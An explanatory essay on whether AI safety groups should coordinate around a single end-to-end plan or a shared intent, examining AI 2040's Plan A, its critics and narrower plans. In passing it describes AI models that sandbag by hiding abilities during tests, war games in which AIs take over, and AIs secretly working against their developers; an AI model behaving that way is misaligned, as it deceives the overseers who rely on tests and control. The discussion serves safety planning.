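# Should AI safety coordinate around a single plan or a shared intent?

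## What would it mean for AI safety to share a plan or an intent?

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Such harms include criminals using AI models to build biological weapons, a small group using AI to seize power, and AI systems escaping human control. Many separate groups do this work, and they disagree about how closely they should coordinate. Some people want a single detailed plan that leads from today to a safe outcome, with someone assigned to each task. Others want the groups to agree on a goal and a few limits, then choose their own means. Armies do something similar with "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about.

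### Who belongs to the field, and who runs it

The AI safety field includes companies, nonprofits, academics, government institutes, funders and campaigners. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, matter most to everyone else's work because they build the systems the others worry about. Their own safety efforts vary widely. In spring 2026 a contractor spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with research mentors. The resulting *AI safety ecosystem research notes* (2026) report that the developers DeepSeek and xAI basically had no safety teams, and that Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, seemed to have published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. These are one person's impressions, based mostly on public information, and a secretive company may do more than it shows.

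*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, lists research organizations outside the companies, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and FAR AI. The funders it lists include Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic grantmaker, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which also does its own research. The field also includes campaigners. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a rally against the AI race outside the office of the developer Anthropic in March 2026.

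It can be unclear who counts as part of AI safety. The MATS contractor came across designers of chips that can report how their owners use them, a group that collects stories of "AI psychosis", and a Buddhist initiative on AI ethics. One fellowship program spent perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI risk, so it is hard to say whether its staff count. AI safety researchers have also long been divided from AI ethics researchers, whose work roughly covers fairness, accountability and present-day harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom and found that over 80% of collaborations are within one field, and that a handful of authors connect the two.

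Nobody can give orders to everyone involved in AI safety. A company's safety team answers to its executives, a professor to a university, and a government institute to ministers. A government can bind developers inside its borders but not those abroad. Funders have some influence, but there are many of them, and some deliberately delegate their decisions. On the funding platform Manifund, for example, individual "regrantors" decide independently where money goes, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes the same point about responding to an AI disaster. The response would involve regulators, infrastructure operators, AI labs, cloud providers and civil society, and no single actor has authority over all of them.

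People in the field disagree about whether this is a defect. *Informal leadership structures and AI safety* argues that the field already has informal leaders, who hold influence without anyone being able to tell who is responsible for the result. It recommends explicit, formal leadership instead. *Path to victory*, an essay that grew out of a 2026 fellowship in Sydney, argues that a central authority that draws up a plan and divides the tasks is a fantasy, and would probably make things worse if it existed. Either way, a plan for the whole field would have to rely on persuasion, since people can ignore an assigned step they dislike.

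Groups sometimes coordinate on those terms. The MATS contractor was struck by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing Chinese institutions. It represents China abroad and advises the Chinese government with no staff and almost no budget.

### What the terms mean

An end-to-end plan states who does what, when and why, from the present to a safe outcome, with no step missing. BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches courses on AI safety, uses nearly the same definition. For BlueDot, a list of goals or a description of a good future doesn't qualify, because carrying out every action in the plan would have to leave the world in a good state. The plan should also cover every country and the whole period, and it generally shouldn't require anyone to act significantly against their own interests. BlueDot thinks most documents that people call AI safety plans don't meet this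 very high standard.

A shared intent is an agreed purpose, a desired outcome and a set of limits. Each group chooses its own means. The limits are easy to overlook, but without them "make AI safe" would justify almost anything, including one group undoing another's work.

A theory of victory, a phrase that AI governance researchers took from warfare, falls between a plan and an intent. Convergence Analysis, a research group, splits it into an "endgame", meaning a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible and stays so, and a believable strategy for getting there. "We get lucky" doesn't count as a strategy, because nobody can act on it. A theory of victory explains why a course of action would end well, but it can leave open who does each job. Two groups that want the same endgame can still work against each other if one seeks an international ban on AI development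 beyond some threshold while the other tries to speed up AI for defensive uses. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues use "strategic vision" for much the same thing. The visions they map respond to three dangers: takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims, war between competing powers, and a few people using AI to concentrate power.

The last term is deep uncertainty. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes the usual definition, from Robert Lempert and colleagues (2003). Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how to value them. Central banks face this kind of uncertainty. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) explains that rate-setters can disagree about what has hit the economy, how a policy change will spread through it, and whether inflation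 or unemployment is worse.

Each disagreement has a counterpart in AI, and Convergence Analysis argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions about it. A central bank can still vote and set a rate, but the AI safety field has no committee whose vote would settle the question. According to Mengesha, a policy based on a forecast can fail in these conditions either because the parties never agree on the assumptions and so never act, or because they commit to a forecast and events turn out differently.

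Deep uncertainty is usually an argument against detailed plans, and it does weaken them more than it weakens a shared intent. People can share an intent while disagreeing about how AI works or how soon some ability will arrive. Sharing one is harder when they disagree about which outcomes are worst, because the intent specifies an outcome.

### Three questions, and a range of answers

Arguments about planning tend to conflate whether people should write plans, whether the field should agree on one, and whether groups should keep following it when conditions change. Someone can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Convergence Analysis, for example, wants people in AI governance to spell out their theories of victory but declines to choose among them. Someone else might want the field to agree on one plan but rewrite it every month. The familiar complaint that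 events overtake plans is an objection to following a plan rigidly, and it does little to weaken the case for writing one.

Working on a plan can be useful even if nobody follows the result. One of BlueDot's staff spent more than 100 hours on AI safety strategy. Part of that work was breaking risks into scenarios and scenarios into steps, then looking for ways to block each step. About five risks led to some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions, many of which conflicted. For example, restricting the release of powerful models conflicts with spreading access to them widely. This part of the exercise didn't produce a plan, but it revealed conflicts that a group working only on its own piece could easily miss.

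How much to agree on is a matter of degree. The table runs from the loosest arrangement to the tightest.

| Arrangement | What the groups settle together | What each group settles alone |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Nothing | Everything |
| Agreed goal | The outcome they want | Limits, tasks, timing |
| Goal with limits (a shared intent) | The outcome, and what nobody may do to reach it | Tasks and timing |
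| Complementary projects | The outcome, the limits, and who takes which piece | Methods and most of the timing |
| Full sequence (an end-to-end plan) | Every task, its owner, its order and its date | Details of execution |

Agreement on goals may be the easiest of these to get. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) reviewed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. They found that the bodies had arrived at functionally equivalent priorities for governing AI without a common authority directing them, although the researchers had expected fragmentation. But priorities are easy to write down, and bodies that share them on paper may still act differently.

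In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, agreed on what researchers should study: how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems, how to control them, and how to help society withstand failures. This is close to a set of complementary projects, but it doesn't assign them to anyone. The contributors note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They call the science of child safety comparatively mature and name standardization and adoption among the obstacles to progress. Adding research topics won't remove those obstacles, because somebody has to get the safeguards adopted.

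Other proposals sit lower in the table. *The Missing Piece* calls for a "grand strategy" that joins technical, governance and policy work. BlueDot uses "plan" to cover both of the last two rows, saying that groups can do different things so long as their efforts complement each other and serve one overarching direction. It also found that dividing the work toward safety into milestones lets different groups "own" different ones, although the milestones overlapped.

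### One small aim, written both ways

The difference is easiest to see on a single task. Some AI models can tell when they are undergoing a test and may then hide what they are able to do, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests that still work on such models are among the priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Suppose the aim is for every frontier developer to adopt one. Written as a plan, with invented actors and dates, it might look like this:

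1. By March 2027, a university lab and a nonprofit testing group publish a test that catches nine in ten models trained to hide an ability.
2. By June 2027, two government institutes repeat the result on other models, because no legislature will require a test that only its inventors have tried.
3. By September 2027, the government of the country where most frontier developers have their headquarters makes the test compulsory before release.
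4. By December 2027, those developers run it on every new model, and two more governments copy the law to cover the rest.
5. From January 2028, independent auditors use the access that the law gives them to check the results and publish them. A foundation pays their wages.

Written as an intent, the same aim is shorter:

- Purpose: no developer should release a model with dangerous abilities that went unnoticed because the model hid them.
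- End state: before each release, every frontier developer runs a test that outsiders have shown to catch such hiding, and outsiders can see the result.
- Limits: nobody publishes details that would help a developer train a model to pass. Nobody weakens the test to win a developer's signature. Nobody presents a pass as proof that a model is safe.

If the government in step 3 refuses, the lab, the testing group and the institutes will already have finished all their work under the plan. The developers will have no law to obey, the auditors will have no right of access, and the foundation will be holding money for people who can't start. Everyone will be able to see which step failed and who was responsible for it, which is very useful. But the plan includes no next step, and nobody in the field has the job of writing one.

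A better plan would have a branch for this. Convergence Analysis suspects that a robust theory of victory would be a set of conditionals, with a different course for each scenario, and BlueDot asks what happens when parts of a plan fail. The plan could specify that if there is no law by October, the two institutes will ask the developers to sign a voluntary agreement. That would cover a simple refusal, but it wouldn't help if the government also forbids its own institute to share the test with foreign companies, unless the plan has a branch for that too.

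If the groups share an intent, they respond to the refusal by looking for other ways to achieve it. The testing group can ask developers directly to adopt the test voluntarily. A policy group can take the draft law to another government. The foundation can pay for auditors at any company that will admit them, and campaigners can name the companies that won't. Each group can also tell, without a meeting, that it shouldn't accept a watered-down test in exchange for a signature.

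Groups that share an intent may still coordinate badly. Three of them could approach the same friendly developer with three versions of the test while nobody approaches the unfriendly one abroad. Legislators in one country might decide they don't need a law because of a voluntary deal in another. A plan makes it clear when nobody is responsible for a step. With only a shared intent, each group can go on assuming that another is dealing with enforcement.

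### What is at stake

How much a gap matters depends on the kind of problem. *Path to victory* borrows a distinction from Jay Bailey between walls, which get better with every block, and bridges, which are useless until the last piece is in place. Finding and patching flaws in widely used software is like building a wall, because each patch helps a little, whatever anyone else does. The sandbagging test is more of a bridge, because even an excellent test protects nobody if no developer runs it. The more AI safety consists of bridges, the worse it is to leave each group to find its own place. Mengesha warns that organizations which perfect their crisis plans in isolation may duplicate each other's efforts, build incompatible procedures and leave critical gaps uncovered.

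Close agreement carries the opposite risk. Suppose the plan succeeds and every frontier developer runs the same test, but a new model hides its abilities in a way the test can't detect. All the developers would miss it, and so would the auditors, who are checking the same results. If the groups had worked separately and built four different tests, one of them might have caught it. But the field would have had to fund all four, and people would usually be arguing about which to believe.

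## What do end-to-end plans for AI safety contain?

The invented plan for a sandbagging test had five steps and ran for less than a year. A plan for AI safety as a whole has to cover much more, and very few people have tried to write one. The most complete attempt so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*. In that earlier scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives within a few years, and the story ends either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. Plan A is also a scenario, told year by year to 2040, but the nonprofit offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification and economics.

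Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while other countries are meant to behave realistically, which includes trying to cheat. Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the story's text but did not sign it as a co-author.

The plan is meant to avert an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors faster and faster. After the 2028 election, a new president has five ways to respond. Under Plan D, the companies keep racing. Under Plan C, the US regulates them, but only as far as it can without losing its lead over China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time, and Plan S stops the creation of new AI models. Plan A, the recommended option, is a deal with China to keep developing AI, but slowly.

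### From a deal to monitored data centers

**The agreement.** Several AI scares convince the US president that events are getting out of control, while analysts insist that slowing down alone would give China the advantage. So the president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Other countries with AI industries or chip factories join over the next year or two. This requires leaders in both capitals to believe that superintelligence is close, and either that it is dangerous or that their rival might get it first. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known author, said he thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to change their minds once they see that America's advantage in computing power will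 keep them behind. He guessed that the US was less likely than China to want a deal.

**New chips.** The two governments then take joint control of the supply of AI chips. Alexander calls this easy, because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them and only a few factories can make them. The governments would tell these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that they do. One of the manufacturers is TSMC in Taiwan, and Kokotajlo himself gives a war over Taiwan as an example of what could end the deal.

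**Existing chips.** Most existing chips sit in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through sales records. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips. A government that cheated as hard as it could might still put the other 1.5% into a secret project, but Plan A calculates that the project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. This estimate matters because it limits how long every later step can take. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of its authors had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Smuggling makes verification harder, because if China has lost track of some of its chips, it can't prove that it isn't using them, even if it wants to comply.

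**Monitored data centers.** The chips go to licensed sites, where each side can check what the other is doing. Under what the plan calls total research transparency, data centers that train new models publish their activity logs, so anyone can see how a company trained its AI and which values it tried to instill. Data centers that serve customers stay private, and the models stay secret so that terrorists can't strip out the safeguards. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. A government in a hurry could start before the technology is ready by sending people to check that the machines are switched off, but then nobody could use them. In the story, training stops for about six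 months in 2029 while engineers install the equipment.

The world keeps building data centers under the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would go faster than the old one. To prevent that, the US and China must each be able to destroy the other's new computing power. Chips could stop working unless the rival country keeps sending a code. The US could also build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or wreck them without bombing the other's home territory. Kokotajlo says diplomats should find another country if Canadians object.

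### From a rising ceiling to handover

In the early 2030s, companies train better models, up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate. Each government regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator. If one government allows something that frightens the other, the other can see it and can complain, threaten tariffs or, in an extreme case, destroy the data centers. This step depends on regulators who can tell a dangerous training method from a safe one. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the early years, when they are still learning the job.

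Alexander's reason for raising the ceiling at all is that agreements between rivals don't last. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last big American-Russian arms treaty, expired in 2026. Hidden chips also become more dangerous over time as training gets cheaper, until a university's hardware might be enough to build something lethal. Alexander therefore thinks the countries have a decade or two to get what they want out of the deal.

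**A pause near the top human level.** In the mid-2030s the countries stop at AI that matches the top human experts in basically every profession, but is cheaper and faster. The pause applies only to capability. The countries keep making copies, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit it to about one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend" funded by AI. The plan stops at this level on the expectation that such systems would be capable enough to do research and still weak enough to control. Safety during these years depends mainly on keeping the AIs in secure, closely watched facilities, whether or not anyone trusts them. The pause also requires every country and company to refrain from building more capable AI, even when it may be worth a fortune.

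**Years of alignment research.** Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Companies and scientists set vast numbers of AIs to work on it. Those AIs may not be aligned either, so the plan is to use whatever honest work the first ones produce to make the next ones more trustworthy. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster. If the problem is still unsolved, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's point that deals like this one don't last long.

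**Handover.** Around 2040, when everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. If someone attempts a coup and orders a launch, the AIs refuse. Superintelligence follows soon afterward, though Alexander says he chose that timing for the story and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they want that long to be sure. Handover requires a proof or test of alignment that nobody has today, and presidents and party leaders would have to trust it enough to surrender their most important powers.

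Measured against BlueDot's definition of a plan, Plan A covers the whole period and all the important countries, and each step leads to the next. It does less well on the condition that nobody should have to act significantly against their own interests. Plan A acknowledges that publishing research would dramatically cut the profits of AI companies, which would have to comply.

Plan A also gives almost every task to presidents, regulators and chip manufacturers, and leaves preparatory work to people who work on AI safety. Kokotajlo wants hardware engineers to build prototypes of the monitoring devices, and policy people to press for chip tracking, whistleblower protections and more AI expertise in government. If the field united behind Plan A, it would mostly be agreeing on what to ask governments for.

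### The authors' odds

The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone but says the alternatives are worse.

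One reason to publish such an unlikely plan is that what is politically possible can change. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to stopping the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that change happens in a crisis and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready. He also recalls that Kokotajlo wanted to set a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a data center ban or a retraining program, voters can ask whether it would lead to as good an outcome as Plan A. Kokotajlo doesn't expect anyone to follow the plan to the letter. He thinks humanity will muddle through if it succeeds at all, and will do so better for having thought through the possibilities.

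The team has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research, and by the end the AIs can usually take over. In a fair number of games the US and China agree to shut everything down, but usually too late. About ten games began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Roughly two of them failed because the players capped computing power but left out the transparency, so alignment research made little progress, and then a new administration lifted the restrictions.

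These games are weak evidence that Plan A would work. The ten games assumed the hardest step from the start, and whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are aligned. The games may be better evidence about which pieces of the plan matter, because the failures came from leaving a piece out.

### What the critics say

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the proposal as "slow everything down", and many people responded to roughly that version. Others read the proposal closely and objected to different steps, and the authors have conceded some of these objections.

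Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, makes the most technical objection, which is that the chips accumulated under the deal would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. The deal slows software progress, but the stock of chips still grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times faster), and a day or less if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

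The threat to destroy data centers is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry it out. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, but in Plan A it would deter countries from punishing a cheat, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own. To keep the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson would rather stop building chips and let software improve slowly, because countries could add chips later if that was a mistake, whereas nobody will want to destroy a trillion dollars' worth of them.

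Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because a safe way of building AI might need ten times the computing power of an unsafe one. He wants the threat to be so damaging to carry out that no government would use it over a trade dispute. If a government does back down, he thinks it will be because the danger didn't look very great. That is not very reassuring, because his main worry is that officials will misjudge the danger.

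Other critics think the deal would never get as far as enforcement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification doesn't settle who ends up stronger. China would like the deal because it gets American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would reject it for the same reasons. Davidson's figures partly support this. The US share of the relevant computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. America keeps its lead, as Kokotajlo says, but it shrinks from ten-to-one to less than two-to-one.

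Even a signed deal would lack a way to settle arguments. A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that real agreements narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do, while Plan A mainly gives two powers better information for threatening each other. Kokotajlo more or less accepts this description. He expects a lot of yelling at first and hopes that formal procedures will develop later. He compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly without trusting each other, although they had a common enemy that both could see.

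Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind on policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can), dislikes big advance plans in general. Krier thinks governments draft strategies that keep their options open, and that a step-by-step guide to the whole economy ends up looking like central planning. In Krier's view, it would also give the state tools that a repressive government could abuse. Krier would rely on trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as biological weapons. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers these objections point by point. It denies that the plan calls for a central planner and says the plan allows far more trial and error than a race does, because it adds ten years in which to make mistakes and publishes the results.

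They seem right about that, if superintelligence is a few years away. Their answer on state power is weaker. They say that the American government can already see into data centers and commandeer companies, and that the monitoring would at least let the public and other countries see the same things. That might restrain a government that tolerates criticism, but Krier is worried about governments that don't.

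Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained, as many readers did, that it is hard to tell which parts of the story the authors recommend and which they merely expect. For example, foreigners get a smaller citizens' dividend than Americans, which the authors think is realistic but don't advocate. Ngo also disliked the assumption that America can regulate AI only if China does the same. Kokotajlo changed his mind about this, and in the interview, less than three weeks after publication, he said that the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. One rule might make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He thinks this would slow Chinese developers too, since they copy so much from American ones.

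Timing is another reason to start domestically. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. The original first step, the deal with China, begins in 2029 in the story. By his forecast, it has about a 50% chance of coming too late.

Some critics want to go further than Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts it would work. Soares expects people who do alignment research with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. The best outcome he can imagine is that the attempt frightens leaders into Plan S. Plan A takes Plan S seriously but argues that a full stop would be less stable. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he came to believe that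 such agreements could last for decades.

Many others reject the premise. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario implausible, and the writer Ramez Naam calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian responses to a made-up threat. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, agrees that anyone who disagrees with him about that should oppose Plan A. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure which side is right. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and that everyone become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honor it, because they have crossed earlier red lines with little hesitation.

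### Narrower documents

Plan A took most of its authors' time for a year. Other documents cited as plans are less ambitious, and each leaves out large parts of the problem.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, covers the engineering side of safety for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from many actors' behavior without any one of them being at fault. It addresses only the first two in depth. Against misuse, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and then restricts who can reach them. Against misalignment, it tries to train the model well and protects itself in case the training fails. The paper describes the work inside a company in more detail than Plan A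 does, but it is a research agenda with no timetable, and it doesn't settle who should slow down if the research isn't ready.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, focuses instead on laws and treaties. In the first phase, countries immediately ban the development of superintelligence and the riskiest routes to it, aiming to prevent it for 20 years. In the second, they build international institutions so that rivalry doesn't undo the bans. In the third, scientists work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. The plan describes the institutions in the first two phases in detail, but the third phase is mostly a list of sciences that don't exist yet.

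*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and track chips to check compliance. Plan A includes many of the same measures but uses them to steer AI progress, whereas MIRI would use them to halt it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025 because he hadn't seen a good one. He assumes that an AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company could exist by 2027, that no great scientific breakthrough comes first, and that nobody slows down much. Under those conditions, he sets two minimum goals. Companies must prevent the theft of their models and secrets, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be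 secretly working against them. He lists the most urgent research and admits that the plan is incomplete. It has almost nothing on governments, China or what happens after the first success. When Plan A came out, Hobbhahn first thought that it needed too many unlikely things to go right. On reflection, he decided that the problem was just very hard and that Plan A was the best plan available.

These documents don't fit together that well as parts of one larger plan, with *A Narrow Path* or MIRI's treaty for governments, Google DeepMind's approach for developers and Hobbhahn's list for emergencies. Hobbhahn counts on AI to speed up alignment research within a few years, while *A Narrow Path* would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. Anyone combining them would have to decide where AI-assisted alignment research ends and AI improving other AI begins.

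| | Plan A | Google DeepMind's approach | *A Narrow Path* | Hobbhahn's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | US and Chinese governments, then others | One developer | National governments, then treaty bodies | Leading AI companies and safety researchers |
| Sequence | Deal, chip control, monitoring, rising ceiling, pause, research, handover | Test for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, argue that the system is safe | Bans, international institutions, new science | Minimum safeguards first, more ambitious research alongside |
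| Trigger | AI scares that persuade a president | Test results | None; governments should act at once | The prospect of AI that can replace top researchers by 2027 |
| Enforcement | Inspection, public logs, threat to destroy data centers | The company's own decisions | Licenses and national law, then a treaty | Companies' willingness |
| Fallback | Destroy new computing power, or extend the pause | Safeguards that still work if training fails | National bans stay in force if the treaty is slow | None if a company refuses |

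## What would a single plan gain, and how easily could it fail?

People in AI safety haven't united behind Plan A or any of the narrower documents. Brandon Riggs, who came to the field from entrepreneurship and business strategy, thinks they should unite behind one public plan. Riggs's 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, proposes a plan short enough to grasp quickly and complete enough that AI would be safe if every part succeeded. Readers could click on any part for more detail, and the community would keep improving the plan.

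### The case for one plan

Riggs asked about 30 people who worked on AI what the overall plan was, beginning at an effective altruism conference in the Bay Area. They named no common plan, and many didn't think of their own work as part of one. These were a newcomer's conversations, not a survey, and they took place well before Plan A came out. But if the field had been following a plan, some of these people would presumably have heard of it.

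Riggs suggests that people ask whether AI will be safe if their own project succeeds completely. Usually the answer is no. If Redwood Research, a nonprofit, finds a way to control even a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims, somebody still has to get every developer to use that method. If the Center for Human-Compatible AI finds a way of training AI that solves alignment, somebody has to persuade OpenAI to spend hundreds of millions of dollars rebuilding its systems and Google to start again with a new method. A treaty between the US and China wouldn't be enough either, because somebody has to enforce it and deal with everyone who didn't sign.

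Quite different projects therefore depend on the same unsolved problem of getting everyone to adopt the solution. The writer Holden Karnofsky described this "deployment problem" in December 2022, according to Riggs, who was surprised that it hadn't become a major area of work since. In *There should be ‘general managers’ for more of the world’s important problems*, Ransohoff calls such problems "orphaned" because many people discuss them and work on parts of them, but nobody feels responsible for delivering the whole outcome. Ransohoff proposes giving each such problem a manager, which would be much easier than getting the whole field to agree on a plan.

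On paper, the adoption problem is less neglected than it was. Most of the early steps in Plan A are about enforcement. Riggs would also have been happy to start with *A Narrow Path*, but complains that it promises auditing and monitoring without explaining what the auditors would do.

Riggs's other main argument is about wasted work. A carpenter might hear that the neighbors are building a community center and spend months carving a door for it, only to find that the building is an open-air pavilion with no walls. Talking to other carpenters wouldn't have helped, because they could all have coordinated perfectly on a door that nobody needed. Riggs fears that a substantial part of AI safety research is like this but doesn't identify which part, so the story illustrates how waste could happen without showing how much there is.

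A shared plan will have flaws, so Riggs's rule is to keep the best available plan until someone offers a better one. Riggs's own draft plan is to solve four problems (misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and find a way to enforce the solutions worldwide. Riggs admits that this involves an enormous amount of "magic wand waving" but argues that visible flaws attract people and money to fix them. A reader of the post found that only one plan on AI-Plans, a website where people post and rate plans, had a score above zero, which gives some support to the worry that people criticize plans without replacing them.

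The rule makes sense for choosing among plans that might work, but less sense when a critic shows that a plan can't work, because the critic shouldn't have to invent a new one before people stop following it. Riggs does let critics add to a list of known problems. But a plan can attract attention to its flaws even if no one follows it, and people who weren't following a bad plan would go on doing whatever they now think is most useful.

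### What writing out the steps reveals

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argue that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal improves the world. The writer puts the proposal into a scenario, keeps asking what happens next, and checks whether each actor is doing what best serves its own interests. For instance, if two countries sign a treaty to stop racing, both will probably look for ways to break out of it.

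Turner and Kokotajlo quote the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do after beating China to AGI. If America wins by a year, China will declare an emergency and race to catch up. During that year, America could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until its lead runs out. The goal of winning the race doesn't help it choose among these options. Similarly, whether retraining displaced workers makes sense depends on how long AI will take to learn the new jobs as well.

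Turner and Kokotajlo also test the idea of making AI companies legally liable for harm against a scenario in which a company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not be aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can keep using the AI and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and give up the lead. Liability law doesn't resolve this dilemma. They accept that the law might still help with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and that a modest policy doesn't have to solve everything.

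Writing the story that became Plan A exposed a mistake. Its writers wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers, but then realized that the two sides would struggle to check on each other because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed their real policy priorities. This is one example, and they chose it themselves, but a general call for an "international agreement" could easily have hidden the problem.

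The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details that don't matter, since a story doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about. Busy officials would rather have a short list. Writers can also become more confident without having resolved what confused them. Perhaps the biggest danger is becoming too attached to one future, which may be unlikely even if it is the writer's best guess. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) explains that this anchoring, in which a first estimate shapes all the later ones, is more likely when planners work from a single scenario. One reader objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, citing American tariffs and export controls. A plan could therefore pass the test and still fail because a president acted on a whim.

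All this is a good reason to write detailed plans, but not a reason for everyone to adopt the same one. Turner and Kokotajlo compare a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract, which is reasonable to require but isn't enough to win the job. The comparison also favors having several plans, since a client who asks for blueprints usually wants them from more than one builder.

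### Objections and replies

Riggs anticipates the objection that a shared plan creates a single point of failure. If the plan rests on a wrong assumption about how AI will develop, the whole field makes the same mistake at once. Riggs agrees that this is a danger, but replies that planners can identify where the plan is most likely to be wrong and reserve some resources for alternatives. This would help with doubts that people already have, but it wouldn't do much about a mistake that nobody has noticed, because the people who made the mistake would also decide which alternatives to fund.

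A related worry is that the field would settle on an approach too early and rule out a strange idea that would have worked. Riggs answers that if people agree the field should try many approaches, then that is the plan, and they can carry it out better when everyone knows what the field is doing.

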